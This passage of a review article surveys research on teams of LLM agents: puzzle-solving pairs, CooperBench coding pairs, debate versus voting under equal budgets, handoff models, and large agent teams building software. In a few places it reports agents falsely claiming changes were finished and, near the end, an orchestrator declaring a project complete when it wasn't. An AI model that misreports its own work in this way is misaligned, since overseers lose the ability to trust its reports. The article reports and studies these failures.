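| An agent had all the data and computed the wrong answer | 86 | 619 instead of 620 |

Only the last row is a clear failure to combine known facts. In the most common failure, agents stopped before gathering the information. The middle row depends partly on the rules, which required every agent to submit the full answer. A team with an orchestrator submits one answer, so its members can disagree without failing the task. Over 95% of both successful and failed runs included some kind of checking, so the checking these agents did wasn't much use.

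### Two halves of one map

A pair of agents is the simplest case, and a better test of whether combining facts is hard in itself. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models 32 kinds of puzzle that one model can usually solve alone. Each agent got only part of the puzzle, too little to solve it, and the two could exchange up to 50 rounds of messages. A program scored the answer between 0 and 1. The collaboration tax is the score of one agent with the whole puzzle minus the pair's score.

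Sun and colleagues added a control that Silo-Bench lacks. They gave one agent both partial versions, exactly as the pair would have seen them, and had it merge them alone. The scores are averages over 11 models.

| | Spatial (mazes and routes) | Relational (family trees and graphs) | Constraints (schedules and logic puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, whole puzzle | 0.748 | 0.897 | 0.867 |
| One agent, both parts | 0.699 | 0.869 | 0.841 |
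| Two agents, one part each | 0.426 | 0.697 | 0.738 |
| Average share of the solo score that pairs lost | 44% | 24% | 15% |

A single agent lost at most 0.05 when merging the two parts. The remaining 80 to 86% of the loss appeared only when two agents had to merge the parts by talking to each other. So at least with two small pieces, the models can combine the facts but have trouble doing so through conversation. This may not hold for a hundred pieces, where the volume of data is also a difficulty.

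Performance drops most on mazes because the agents need a common way to describe positions. One agent may write the row first and the other the column. A single misplaced step then ruins the rest of a route, whereas a wrong answer about one cousin in a family tree doesn't affect the other answers. In one street map, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped rows and columns when listing its walls, so it reported walls that didn't exist. The other agent corrected some coordinates but never questioned the list, and the two agreed on a route based on it.

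A separate model checked every conversation for four habits: basing each claim on something one of the agents could see, asking the partner a specific question, writing down the combined facts before proposing an answer, and reworking the partner's proposed answer before accepting it. Successful pairs did all four much more often, and 67% of failed conversations lacked at least two of them.

In one failed attempt, two GPT-4o mini agents with six clues each took turns announcing a clue and drawing a conclusion. Neither asked for the facts it was missing, and they got one of twelve answers right.

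### Four instructions

Since the models could do the merging, Sun and colleagues tried telling them how to talk. They added four rules to the instructions:

- Give the source of every claim.
- Ask a specific question in your second message.
- List the combined facts before proposing an answer.
- Don't finish until the other agent has shown its own recalculation.

Together, the rules recovered 38% of the loss (±14 points). They recovered 27% on spatial puzzles, 41% on relational ones and 53% on constraint ones, all with wide margins of error. Conversations took fewer turns, falling from an average of 18.2 to 15.9, but the agents wrote 43% more text.

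Most of the benefit seems to depend on the recalculation rule. Without it, the other three rules recovered only 10% of the loss, and almost none on spatial puzzles. Leaving out the rule about listing the combined facts only lowered recovery from 38% to 36%. This is a little surprising, because listing them was the habit that best predicted success in the original conversations. Perhaps an agent that has to show its recalculation must write out the combined facts anyway.

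### Who pays when the partners are unequal?

Sun and colleagues also paired a weak model, GPT-4.1 nano, with each of three strong ones. The table compares each mixed pair with two copies of the strong model. Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.352.

| Strong model | Two copies of it | With GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.932 | 0.71 to 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.869 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.802 | 0.72 to 0.73 |

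A pair made up of a strong and a weak model scores well above the average of its members' scores. Replacing a strong partner with a weak one lowers the score by 0.07 to 0.23, while the weak model's score roughly doubles when it has a strong partner. Sun and colleagues conclude that the stronger partner bears the burden, though their sample is small, with three pairs that all include the same weak model.

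They also divide each pair's score with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that credits each player with its average contribution. For two players,

φ<sub>1</sub> = ½ (v<sub>1</sub> + v<sub>12</sub> − v<sub>2</sub>)

where v<sub>1</sub> and v<sub>2</sub> are the players' separate scores (here, the scores of two copies of each model) and v<sub>12</sub> is the joint score. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 nano this gives 0.624 and 0.107. Both are 0.245 below the model's own score. The formula takes the same amount from both players in every pair, so it can't show that one of them bears more of the cost. The direct comparison in the table is the better evidence.

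### Two programmers who can't see each other's code

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on more realistic work, using 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Both agents start from the same code, and each gets one feature to add. The features are compatible but usually require changes to the same lines. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other at any time. At the end, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. For comparison, one agent adds both features alone.

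| Model | One agent succeeds | Two agents succeed | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues report an average loss of 30% in their summary and 41% in an appendix that adjusts for difficulty. Adding up the successes in the table gives a loss of about 46%.

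In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent adds its own feature, part of this decline is probably because there is more work that can go wrong. If each agent independently had an 83% chance of doing its part, which fits the two-agent result, three agents would succeed 57% of the time and four 47%. The real decline is steeper, so each new agent also seems to make the work harder for the others. Khatua and colleagues say that human teams, by contrast, usually gain from extra members, though Brooks would have disagreed, at least about software.

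The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, which helped only to avoid simple merge conflicts. With GPT-5, the changes merged directly and passed the tests in 20.4% of tasks when the agents could talk and in 13.9% when they couldn't. After a program repaired the simple merge conflicts, the success rate was 27.9% either way, and the other models showed no significant benefit from talking either.

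The agents failed to combine what they knew because they mostly discussed who would edit which lines, and rarely what the code should do. In one task, both had to add an option to the same function in Jinja, a Python tool for filling in templates. They exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about line numbers. One agent correctly set its option to be off by default. The other reported that option as on, and neither noticed the conflict. Walden Yan's Flappy Bird example shows the same problem between agents that couldn't talk to each other, but here the conflicting values were in the agents' messages.

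Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs closely and assigned each a main cause.

| Cause | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | One agent explained its plan, and the other worked as if that code wouldn't exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent promised a change, or reported it finished, and didn't make it |
| Communication | 26% | An agent didn't share something important or left a question unanswered |

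Communication failure was the main problem in only about a quarter of these runs. In the largest group, the agent had the information and didn't use it. Khatua and colleagues suspect this is partly because training teaches models to distrust claims they can't check, and here each agent had to rely on claims about code it couldn't see.

The main limit of the test is that the agents can't see each other's branches. Human programmers normally can, and many of these errors would be obvious to an agent that could too. Khatua and colleagues suggest simpler substitutes, such as pasting the exact function signature into a message. Planning early also helps. Pairs that sent a plan in their first turn had merge conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for the others.

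### Sorting failures into kinds

Each of these studies has its own list of failures. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues proposed a general one, MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), which sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. To test whether the definitions were clear, three people independently labelled the records of 15 runs. Their agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labelled a larger set of runs.

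*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the list of failure kinds to agents that estimate probabilities for prediction markets. In one case, the agents criticised each other's estimates until a minority that had been right gave in, which counts as misalignment. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, which counts as poor checking. In a third, the agents drifted to the midpoint of their estimates, which didn't fit any single kind.

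Lists like this help show what to fix, but the share of failures they assign to each cause is not very reliable. One failure often has several causes, so the shares depend on whether researchers count them all, as Liu and colleagues do, or only the main one, as Khatua and colleagues do. The people and models that label the failures also disagree. The four experts who checked Sun and colleagues' labels had an agreement score of only 0.40 on whether an agent's claims had a source. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models acting as judges can give different detailed causes for the same failure, and that different models tend to fail in different ways. Shares measured with one model may therefore not apply to another.

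### What newer models still get wrong

Some failures have almost disappeared in stronger models. In Sun and colleagues' puzzles, 14% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's conversations were still going after 50 rounds, compared with 0.4% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's and none of GPT-5's. The loss from working in pairs also shrinks as models improve. The weakest models lost about half of their solo score, while GPT-5 scored 0.994 alone and 0.932 as a pair, a loss of about 6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better as pairs than alone on constraint puzzles.

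In most of the remaining errors, the agents accepted an answer too soon. In one maze, two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro exchanged four messages, agreed on the first step and stopped. In another, one copy wrote out a combined map with a wall at a certain square, proposed a route through that square and ended the conversation in the same message, so its partner could not object. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also showed the problems with promises and expectations in CooperBench.

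All these models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which may do better, but the trend is less encouraging for programming than for puzzles. In CooperBench, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost a larger share of their solo success than either Qwen model. The weakest models had little solo success to lose, since Qwen3-30B solved only 6% of the tasks alone. But MiniMax-M2, a much better programmer than either Qwen model, lost the most.

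## With the same budget, when does a team beat a single agent?

Five agents that discuss a question for three rounds make 15 model calls. If they beat an agent that makes one call, the improvement may come from the discussion or from the 14 extra calls. Anthropic's research system outperformed a single agent but used several times as many tokens, so its result has the same two possible explanations. Giving the single agent as much computation as the team shows whether the discussion helped. The single agent can use it to think for longer, or to answer the question several times and take the most common answer.

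*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), which presents a method for making such comparisons, reanalyses an experiment by Choi and colleagues that shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and test, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and five copies of a model that answered separately and then debated were right 71.5% of the time. But a vote over the five answers given before the debate was right 74.7% of the time. The debate used more tokens than the vote and lost part of the gain from the extra answers.

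### What the same tokens would buy

A vote over five answers still uses fewer tokens than a debate, because debaters write several answers each and read each other's. If K agents debate for T rounds, and each reads the others' latest answers, the same tokens would pay for this many independent answers:

k = KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

The debaters write KT answers in total, and in every round after the first, each debater also reads K − 1 answers. The answer makes up a share r of the tokens in an independent attempt, and the prompt makes up the rest. With five agents, three rounds and r = 0.2, k is 15 + 8 = 23, so a fair comparison for this debate is a vote over about 23 independent answers.

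Budgets rarely match exactly, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts a team's win only if its opponent used at least as much budget as the team, and counts a team's failure to win only if its opponent used no more. All other results are treated as undetermined.

Under the rule, 51 of 516 team configurations from nine published studies were ahead, 356 were not, and 109 were undetermined. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single answer, but 53 of those leads disappeared when the team was compared with a vote over several answers. Most of those 53 leads were small enough to be chance anyway. Six of the nine studies were designed to question the benefits of teams, so these counts don't show how often teams help in general.

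Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new test with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 250 hard multiple-choice questions. Five copies of the model debating for three rounds got 56.7% right, using 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 independent answers got 58.1% right, using 13,982 tokens. The difference is within the margin of error, but debating is unlikely to have had an advantage of more than 3.5 points over voting.

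In that test, every agent had the same question and the same information, so by the data processing inequality their messages couldn't add information. Communication has a better chance of helping when agents have different information. In a second test, five agents each saw the same four facts favouring a wrong option, plus two of six other facts favouring the right one. Agents that debated chose correctly 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote over 30 answers produced without communication, which used nearly the same number of tokens.

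The debate scored 18.2%, clearly better than the vote but worse than guessing among the four options. A single agent that saw all the facts got 92.5% right with 777 tokens, about a thirtieth of what the debate used. Debaters who received irrelevant messages copied from other questions scored 24.8%, so the real messages seem to have lowered accuracy. Every agent mentioned all its private facts in only 6% of cases. A stronger model would probably do better, since GPT-5 lost little when it worked in pairs on Sun and colleagues' puzzles.

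### Equal thinking on linked questions

Tran and Kiela matched a different resource, the tokens a model uses for reasoning before it answers. They used questions from two test sets, FRAMES and MuSiQue, that require several linked facts. They tested four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The single agent could use the whole thinking budget in one call, while each of five kinds of team divided the same budget among its members.

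The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for the single agent and three of the teams. In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps, workers solve them in order, and another agent writes the answer. In the ensemble, workers answer independently and a judge picks the best answer.

| Thinking budget (tokens) | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
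| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

A budget of 100 tokens is too small for useful reasoning. At every larger budget, the single agent has the best average, but its lead over debate and the ensemble shrinks to less than a point. The sequential team, which is the closest equivalent to a single agent working through the steps in one context, stays behind the single agent throughout.

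There is one fairly consistent exception to the averages. On MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0 and the single agent 41.9. Gemini models tend to stop thinking well before they reach their budget, so a team that makes several calls thinks more in total. When Tran and Kiela told the single agent to list ambiguities and weigh interpretations before answering, it scored 45.5, which removed most of the gap.

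On 1,175 MuSiQue questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the single agent was right on 124 and only the sequential team was right on 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities. This sometimes led it to an answer that the single agent never considered, but it also strayed from the question more often. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the team's reasoning contained the correct answer but its final reply did not.

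Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when a single agent can't make good use of its context, or when the team uses more computation. To test the first condition, they damaged the context given to Qwen3-30B. When they masked tokens or replaced them with random ones, the single agent led when 30% of the tokens were damaged, but the sequential team led when 70% were. When they deleted tokens, the single agent kept a small lead even at the highest level of damage. It also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics. Ordinary long texts often contain irrelevant sentences but seldom have 70% of their words masked or randomized, so this test only weakly supports using teams on them.

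### Six kinds of task

Multi-hop questions don't give a team much to do in parallel. Kim and colleagues compared the five arrangements of agents on tasks that require many actions. Their study, also published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, has grown from 180 configurations (each one model in one arrangement on one benchmark) on four benchmarks to 260 on six. The models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest are GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

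The table gives the single agent's average score and each team's change relative to it. A change of +80.8% on Finance Agent means the average rose from 34.9 to 63.1.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (junior analysts' questions) | 34.9 | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +73.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% | Not given |
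| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | +1.7% | −19.2% | Not given | Not given |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | 52.2 | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −2.1% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8 | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −39.1% |

Across all the benchmarks and kinds of team, the average change is −0.3%, which isn't much use as a guide to any particular task.

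The logs suggest why the two extremes differ. To craft a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks to the grid and crafts the item. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can see the inventory, so only the crafting needed its own agent. To analyse a merger for Finance Agent, three agents can separately study the news and regulation, the company's filings and the effects on its operations. A single agent had to research these topics one search at a time and didn't get far with any of them.

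Kim and colleagues describe the budgets as matched, but the limits in their appendix look uneven. A single agent could take up to 10 steps. A decentralized team of three had three rounds of three steps per agent, or 27 in total, and a centralized team could take up to 45. All arrangements averaged about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but the reported successes per 1,000 tokens imply that a centralized team used about three times as many tokens as a single agent, and a hybrid team nearly five times as many.

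If the teams had a larger budget, their losses on PlanCraft are even more convincing. Under the directional rule in *PACE*, the gain on Finance Agent is undetermined, because nobody knows how well a single agent would have done with 45 steps. A single agent probably wouldn't have closed the whole gap, since single agents used an average of only 7.2 of their 10 allowed turns.

### The price of coordinating

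The table gives the overhead (in extra turns) and the redundancy (from 0 to 1) that Kim and colleagues measured for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Turns | Overhead | Redundancy | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 7.2 | 0% | 0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 0.48 | 37.0% |
| Decentralized | 26.1 | 263% | 0.50 | 47.7% |
| Centralized | 27.7 | 285% | 0.41 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 0.46 | 45.2% |

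Decentralized teams took more than three and a half times as many turns as a single agent, and their success rate was one percentage point higher. Hybrid teams took over six times as many turns as the single agent and had a slightly lower success rate.

The study also fits a curve to the number of turns T for a team of n agents:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)<sup>1.724</sup>

This gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten. Doubling the size of a team roughly triples the turns. The main experiments used no more than four agents, so the figure for ten is an extrapolation, and teams of the same size differed a lot. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralized teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

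The study's abstract reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times. This is an estimate of the extra work caused by failures, based on the tokens in the logs. The difference in failure rates is far smaller, with independent teams failing 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts a configuration's score from the model's ability, the task and the arrangement of agents. In this formula, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to

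0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's score on the task, measured in standard deviations above the average. The benefit is zero when P is 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. Above that, the formula predicts that more agents will make things worse. A plausible reason is that a good single agent leaves few errors for a team to fix, while the coordination takes just as many turns.

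The exact threshold is uncertain. The 95% interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the second number is exactly right, the crossover could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The benchmarks also don't follow the rule very well. Single agents scored 34.4 on Terminal-Bench, well below the threshold, but centralized teams did worse. Single agents scored 62.9 on Workbench, well above the threshold, but decentralized teams did slightly better. However, the rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

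The statistical support is also weaker than one would expect from 260 configurations. Results on the same benchmark tend to be similar, so for some questions the study has closer to six independent observations. Adjusting for this raised the p-value for the link between a high single-agent score and a smaller benefit from extra agents from 0.004 to 0.105. Kim and colleagues still call the threshold their most robust finding, because the single agent's score remains a significant predictor by itself. But this only means that all arrangements do better on tasks where a single agent scores well.

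The evidence for a penalty on tasks with many tools has the same weakness. An agent has to read every tool's description and work out how to use the tool, and a team with a fixed budget has fewer tokens per agent for this. The estimated effect was in this direction, but its p-value rose from 0.002 to 0.205 after the adjustment. Workbench had the most tools of any benchmark, 16, yet it is one of the three where some kind of team gained more than 5%.

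With four benchmarks, the formula explained about 51% of the variation in the scores of configurations left out of the fit. With six, it explains about 37%, or 41% with a better measure of the models' ability. A formula that uses only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the measurements of overhead and redundancy add almost no explanatory power. This may be partly because Kim and colleagues used one overhead figure for each arrangement on all six benchmarks, although coordination must take more effort on some tasks than on others.

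The formula is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores. It picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a formula based only on the model's ability. But for three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it always recommended a hybrid team, which was never the best arrangement.

### When is a handoff worth it?

These findings suggest that whether a team beats a single agent on the same budget depends on what limits the single agent. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) expresses this idea as a formula for tasks with many consecutive steps. As a single agent's context grows with every step, the agent becomes more likely to make a mistake. A team can give each worker a fresh context, but every handoff loses some information.

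Let ε(c) be the chance that a step goes wrong when the agent has c tokens in its context. The loss for that step is g(c) = −ln(1 − ε(c)), which is close to ε(c) when errors are rare. If the steps fail independently, their losses add up to a total G, and the chance of completing the whole task is e<sup>−G</sup>.

The task description has c<sub>0</sub> tokens, each step adds k tokens, and a summary for the next worker takes s tokens. At step t, the single agent's context holds c<sub>0</sub> + kt tokens. A fresh worker doing one step has c<sub>0</sub> + s + k. The difference in loss is the attention tax:

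a<sub>t</sub> = g(c<sub>0</sub> + kt) − g(c<sub>0</sub> + s + k)

The handoff tax, h, is the extra loss from working with a summary instead of the full history, apart from the effect of the shorter context. If every worker does one step, a task of L steps needs L − 1 handoffs, and the team wins when

a<sub>2</sub> + a<sub>3</sub> + … + a<sub>L</sub> > (L − 1) × h

If g rises in a straight line, with slope λ, this simplifies to

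L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

Anchan and Sen illustrate this with an agent that checks a ledger, one transaction per step. They assume a task description of 1,000 tokens, 400 tokens per transaction, summaries of 300 tokens, a handoff tax of 0.02 and g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c. The right-hand side is then 2 × (0.02 + 0.0015) / 0.002 = 21.5, so the team beats a single agent from 22 transactions onwards.

For long tasks, the best number of steps per worker is about √(2h / (λk)), which is 4.5 here. Giving each worker only one step is worse because it requires the most handoffs. The table applies the model to ledgers of different lengths.

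| Transactions | Single agent succeeds | One transaction per worker | Five transactions per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 5% | 16% |

If a longer context doesn't make the agent worse, λ is zero and the team never wins, however long the task is. Tran and Kiela assume no such decline in their theoretical argument. Meyerson and colleagues' million-step puzzle is at the other extreme, because a handoff lost almost nothing.

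### A test on generated ledgers

Anchan and Sen then tested the model with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, on generated ledgers of deposits, withdrawals, fees and temporary holds. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by number, so an agent had to find the amount in its context or in a note from the previous worker. In the team, each worker handled five transactions and left a note with the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions.

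They measured the two taxes separately from the team's results. The single agent's chance of getting a step wrong rose from 2.7% with fewer than 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with more than 36,000. To measure the handoff tax, they had an agent process twelve transactions, then process the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. The tax was 0.036 per handoff. From these measurements, the model predicted that teams would start to beat the single agent at 10 transactions.

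For each ledger length, the table shows the share of 100 ledgers in which every step was right and every note had the correct balance. It leaves out percentage fees because one wrong balance makes all later fees wrong.

| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, actual | Team, predicted | Team, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
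| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The team won at all three lengths, and the predictions were off by no more than nine points. The team also got the final balance right more often, on 64, 18 and 10 ledgers compared with 49, 4 and 0 for the single agent.

The test doesn't confirm the predicted crossover at 10 transactions, because the shortest ledger tested had 20. The handoff tax is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.18, and the details of the analysis were settled only after all the runs were complete.

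The budgets were matched for each step, but the team's notes were extra, so at 20 transactions the team wrote 1,611 tokens per ledger and the single agent wrote 806. By 100 transactions they wrote about the same amount, and the single agent had read ten times as much as the team (2 million tokens against 200,000) because it reread its growing history at every step. Caching would reduce the difference in price, but the team's advantage on long ledgers doesn't seem to come from using more tokens.

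### Votes and shared mistakes

Agents can also work on the same step at the same time and vote. Anchan and Sen compare N answers, each with a thinking budget b, with one answer that has a budget of N × b. As N grows, the vote's error rate approaches F, the share of questions on which the model usually gives a wrong answer. More votes can't fix those. The single agent's error rate approaches ε<sub>∞</sub>, its error rate with unlimited thinking. For large enough N, the vote wins if

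F < ε<sub>∞</sub>

In the simplest version of the model, F = ρε, where ε is the error rate of one answer and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two answers. If 5.5% of answers are wrong and ρ is 0.12, F is about 0.7%. Voting then wins if a single agent would still get more than 0.7% of questions wrong however long it thought. This condition applies to voting without discussion, so a win for voting isn't evidence that agents benefit from talking to each other.

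*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) studies votes that pass up through a tree of agents. Each agent reads only a few messages, so the tree can combine more votes than one agent could read. The theory covers yes-or-no questions on which each agent is only slightly better than chance. The paper measures this advantage as a signal μ, where an agent is right with probability (1 + μ)/2.

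Suppose, with made-up numbers, that three agents are each right 55% of the time, which is a signal of 0.10. If their errors are independent and their votes arrive intact, the majority is right 57.5% of the time, a signal of 0.15. If the reader misunderstands one message in five, the votes it receives are right only 53% of the time. The majority is then right 54.5% of the time, a signal of 0.09, which is worse than any one of the agents alone. Over many layers, the signal either grows until it levels off or shrinks towards zero, and the phase transition in the title is the sudden switch between these two outcomes. Correlated errors also make the signal more likely to shrink, because three agents that make the same mistake are no better than one.

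Growing isn't enough to justify the team, because a single agent with the same budget would also improve. If its signal grows in proportion to x<sup>β</sup> with a budget of x, and the tree's signal grows in proportion to N<sup>s</sup> with N agents at the bottom, then splitting a fixed budget B among them gives a signal in proportion to

(B/N)<sup>β</sup> × N<sup>s</sup> = B<sup>β</sup> × N<sup>s−β</sup>

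which increases with N only if s > β. In the example with perfect messages, each layer triples the agents and multiplies the signal by 1.5, so s is ln 1.5 / ln 3, or about 0.37. The tree is worth building if tripling a single agent's budget would multiply its signal by less than 1.5.

Liu, Kong and Pei tested these boundaries in simulations that follow their own assumptions, and cited the results of Kim and colleagues as outside support. Anyone applying the condition to a real team would first have to measure the correlation between errors, the reliability of messages, and β for that model and task.

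### Long inputs, wide searches and time

The strongest evidence for teams comes from tasks where a single agent has to deal with too much material at once. In an experiment by Jwalapuram and colleagues, discussed by Anchan and Sen, models had to work out investors' results from transactions buried in long price tables. GPT-5 scored 57.0 when it answered several times and voted, and 96.5 when experts designed a team with separate agents for each investor. The total cost rose only from about $478 to $555. Software-designed teams gained at most 6.6 points, at two to five times the cost. The expert design barely helped the older GPT-4o, which went from 22.1 to 22.6, probably because it made too many mistakes even on short pieces.

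Length doesn't harm every task equally. In another test, Anchan and Sen put irrelevant prose before arithmetic problems. With 63,000 tokens of it, gpt-oss-20b got 6.0% of the answers wrong, compared with 5.5% with no prose. But it left out the required answer line in 25.5% of its replies, which it never did without the prose. A team would gain nothing on the arithmetic, and repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt might fix the format. On the ledgers, where each step depended on earlier ones, the same model's accuracy collapsed long before 63,000 tokens.

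In this model, the benefit of a team comes from fresh context, not from having several agents. If a task has several separate branches, a single agent that clears its context after each branch and keeps a summary gets the same benefit as a team that works through the branches in turn.

Wide searches are the other promising case. Teams gained at most 9.2% on average on BrowseComp-Plus in the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, but two of the newer models gained much more. The best team raised Gemini 3.0 Pro's score from 36 to 50, Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 34 to 48, and GPT-5.2's only from 45 to 48. Teams therefore mostly helped the models that were weaker at searching alone. Choosing the best of four teams after seeing the results inflates these gains a little, but not by 14 points.

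Teams can also save time, as Anthropic's research system did, though a comparison with equal token budgets ignores this. Kim and colleagues didn't measure elapsed time, but their turn counts suggest that communication can cancel the savings. A decentralized team of three took 26.1 turns in total. Even if the agents always worked in parallel, that would take as long as 8.7 consecutive turns, and a single agent finished in 7.2. Three independent agents took 11.4 turns in total, which could take as little time as 3.8 consecutive turns. They were less accurate than a single agent on most benchmarks but scored 57% higher on Finance Agent, so a team there could be both faster and better without communicating.

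## How do teams of hundreds or thousands of agents hold the overhead down?

In 2026 several developers each put a large team of agents on a single job, and one team had about 10,000 agents. If every agent could message every other, a team that size would have almost 50 million channels. In most of these projects the agents sent each other few messages or none. They shared files and a program that checked their work.

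### Sixteen agents and a compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks. The compiler has 100,000 lines and can compile Linux. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used no orchestrator and gave the agents no way to message each other.

An agent claimed a task by putting a text file with the task's name into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the standard software for combining programmers' changes, made the second one choose another. An agent that finished its task merged the others' changes into its own copy, uploaded the result and removed its claim. Then a new session started with an empty context and had to work out the state of the project from the code and progress notes, much like the next player in Relay.

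These agents had a large set of tests, which Relay's players mostly had to write for themselves. An agent could pick a failing test, work until it passed, and check that the others still passed, without knowing what the other 15 agents were doing. Carlini spent most of the effort on these tests, because agents will solve the wrong problem if the tests are wrong. Each run printed only a few lines and sent the details to a log file, to avoid filling the agent's context. Agents could also run a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent's sample stayed the same between runs, so it could notice anything it had broken. The samples differed between agents, so together they covered all the tests.

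The method broke down when the agents started on Linux, because compiling it is a single test that passes or fails as a whole. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then had each agent compile most of the files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection with the new compiler. If the result worked, the bug was not in that selection, and if it failed, the agent could return some of those files to GCC and try again. Halving the selection each time finds one file at fault among 64 in six rounds. Because their selections differed, the agents found different bugs and could work in parallel again. Bugs that appeared only when two particular files both went through the new compiler required another technique.

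The agents often rewrote functions that already existed, so Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicate code. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, for just under $20,000. The average session read a million tokens, wrote 70,000 and cost about $10. The agents wrote 1,400 tokens for every line of the finished compiler, and a line takes perhaps ten to fifteen. The rest went into reasoning, commands, notes and discarded code.

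### Twenty agents with the output of two or three

Locks worked less well for Cursor, which makes a code editor. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes agents of equal rank that coordinated through one shared file. Each agent locked the file, read what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. Agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it, or crashed while holding it. Twenty agents got through only as much work as two or three, because most of them were waiting for the lock. Carlini's locks probably worked better because each one covered a single task, so a forgotten lock blocked only that task.

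Lin then let agents read the file freely and rejected an update only if the file had changed since the agent had read it. This removed much of the waiting, but the agents still avoided hard problems. They made small, safe changes, and no agent took responsibility for getting a whole feature to work.

Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the designs that followed. In one, a planner wrote the plan, a lead agent assigned tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but every round lasted as long as its slowest worker. Lin next combined the planner and lead in one agent meant to run continuously. It had to plan, research, assign tasks, review code, merge changes and decide when the work was finished. It began to pause at random, do the workers' jobs itself and announce that the project was complete when it wasn't.

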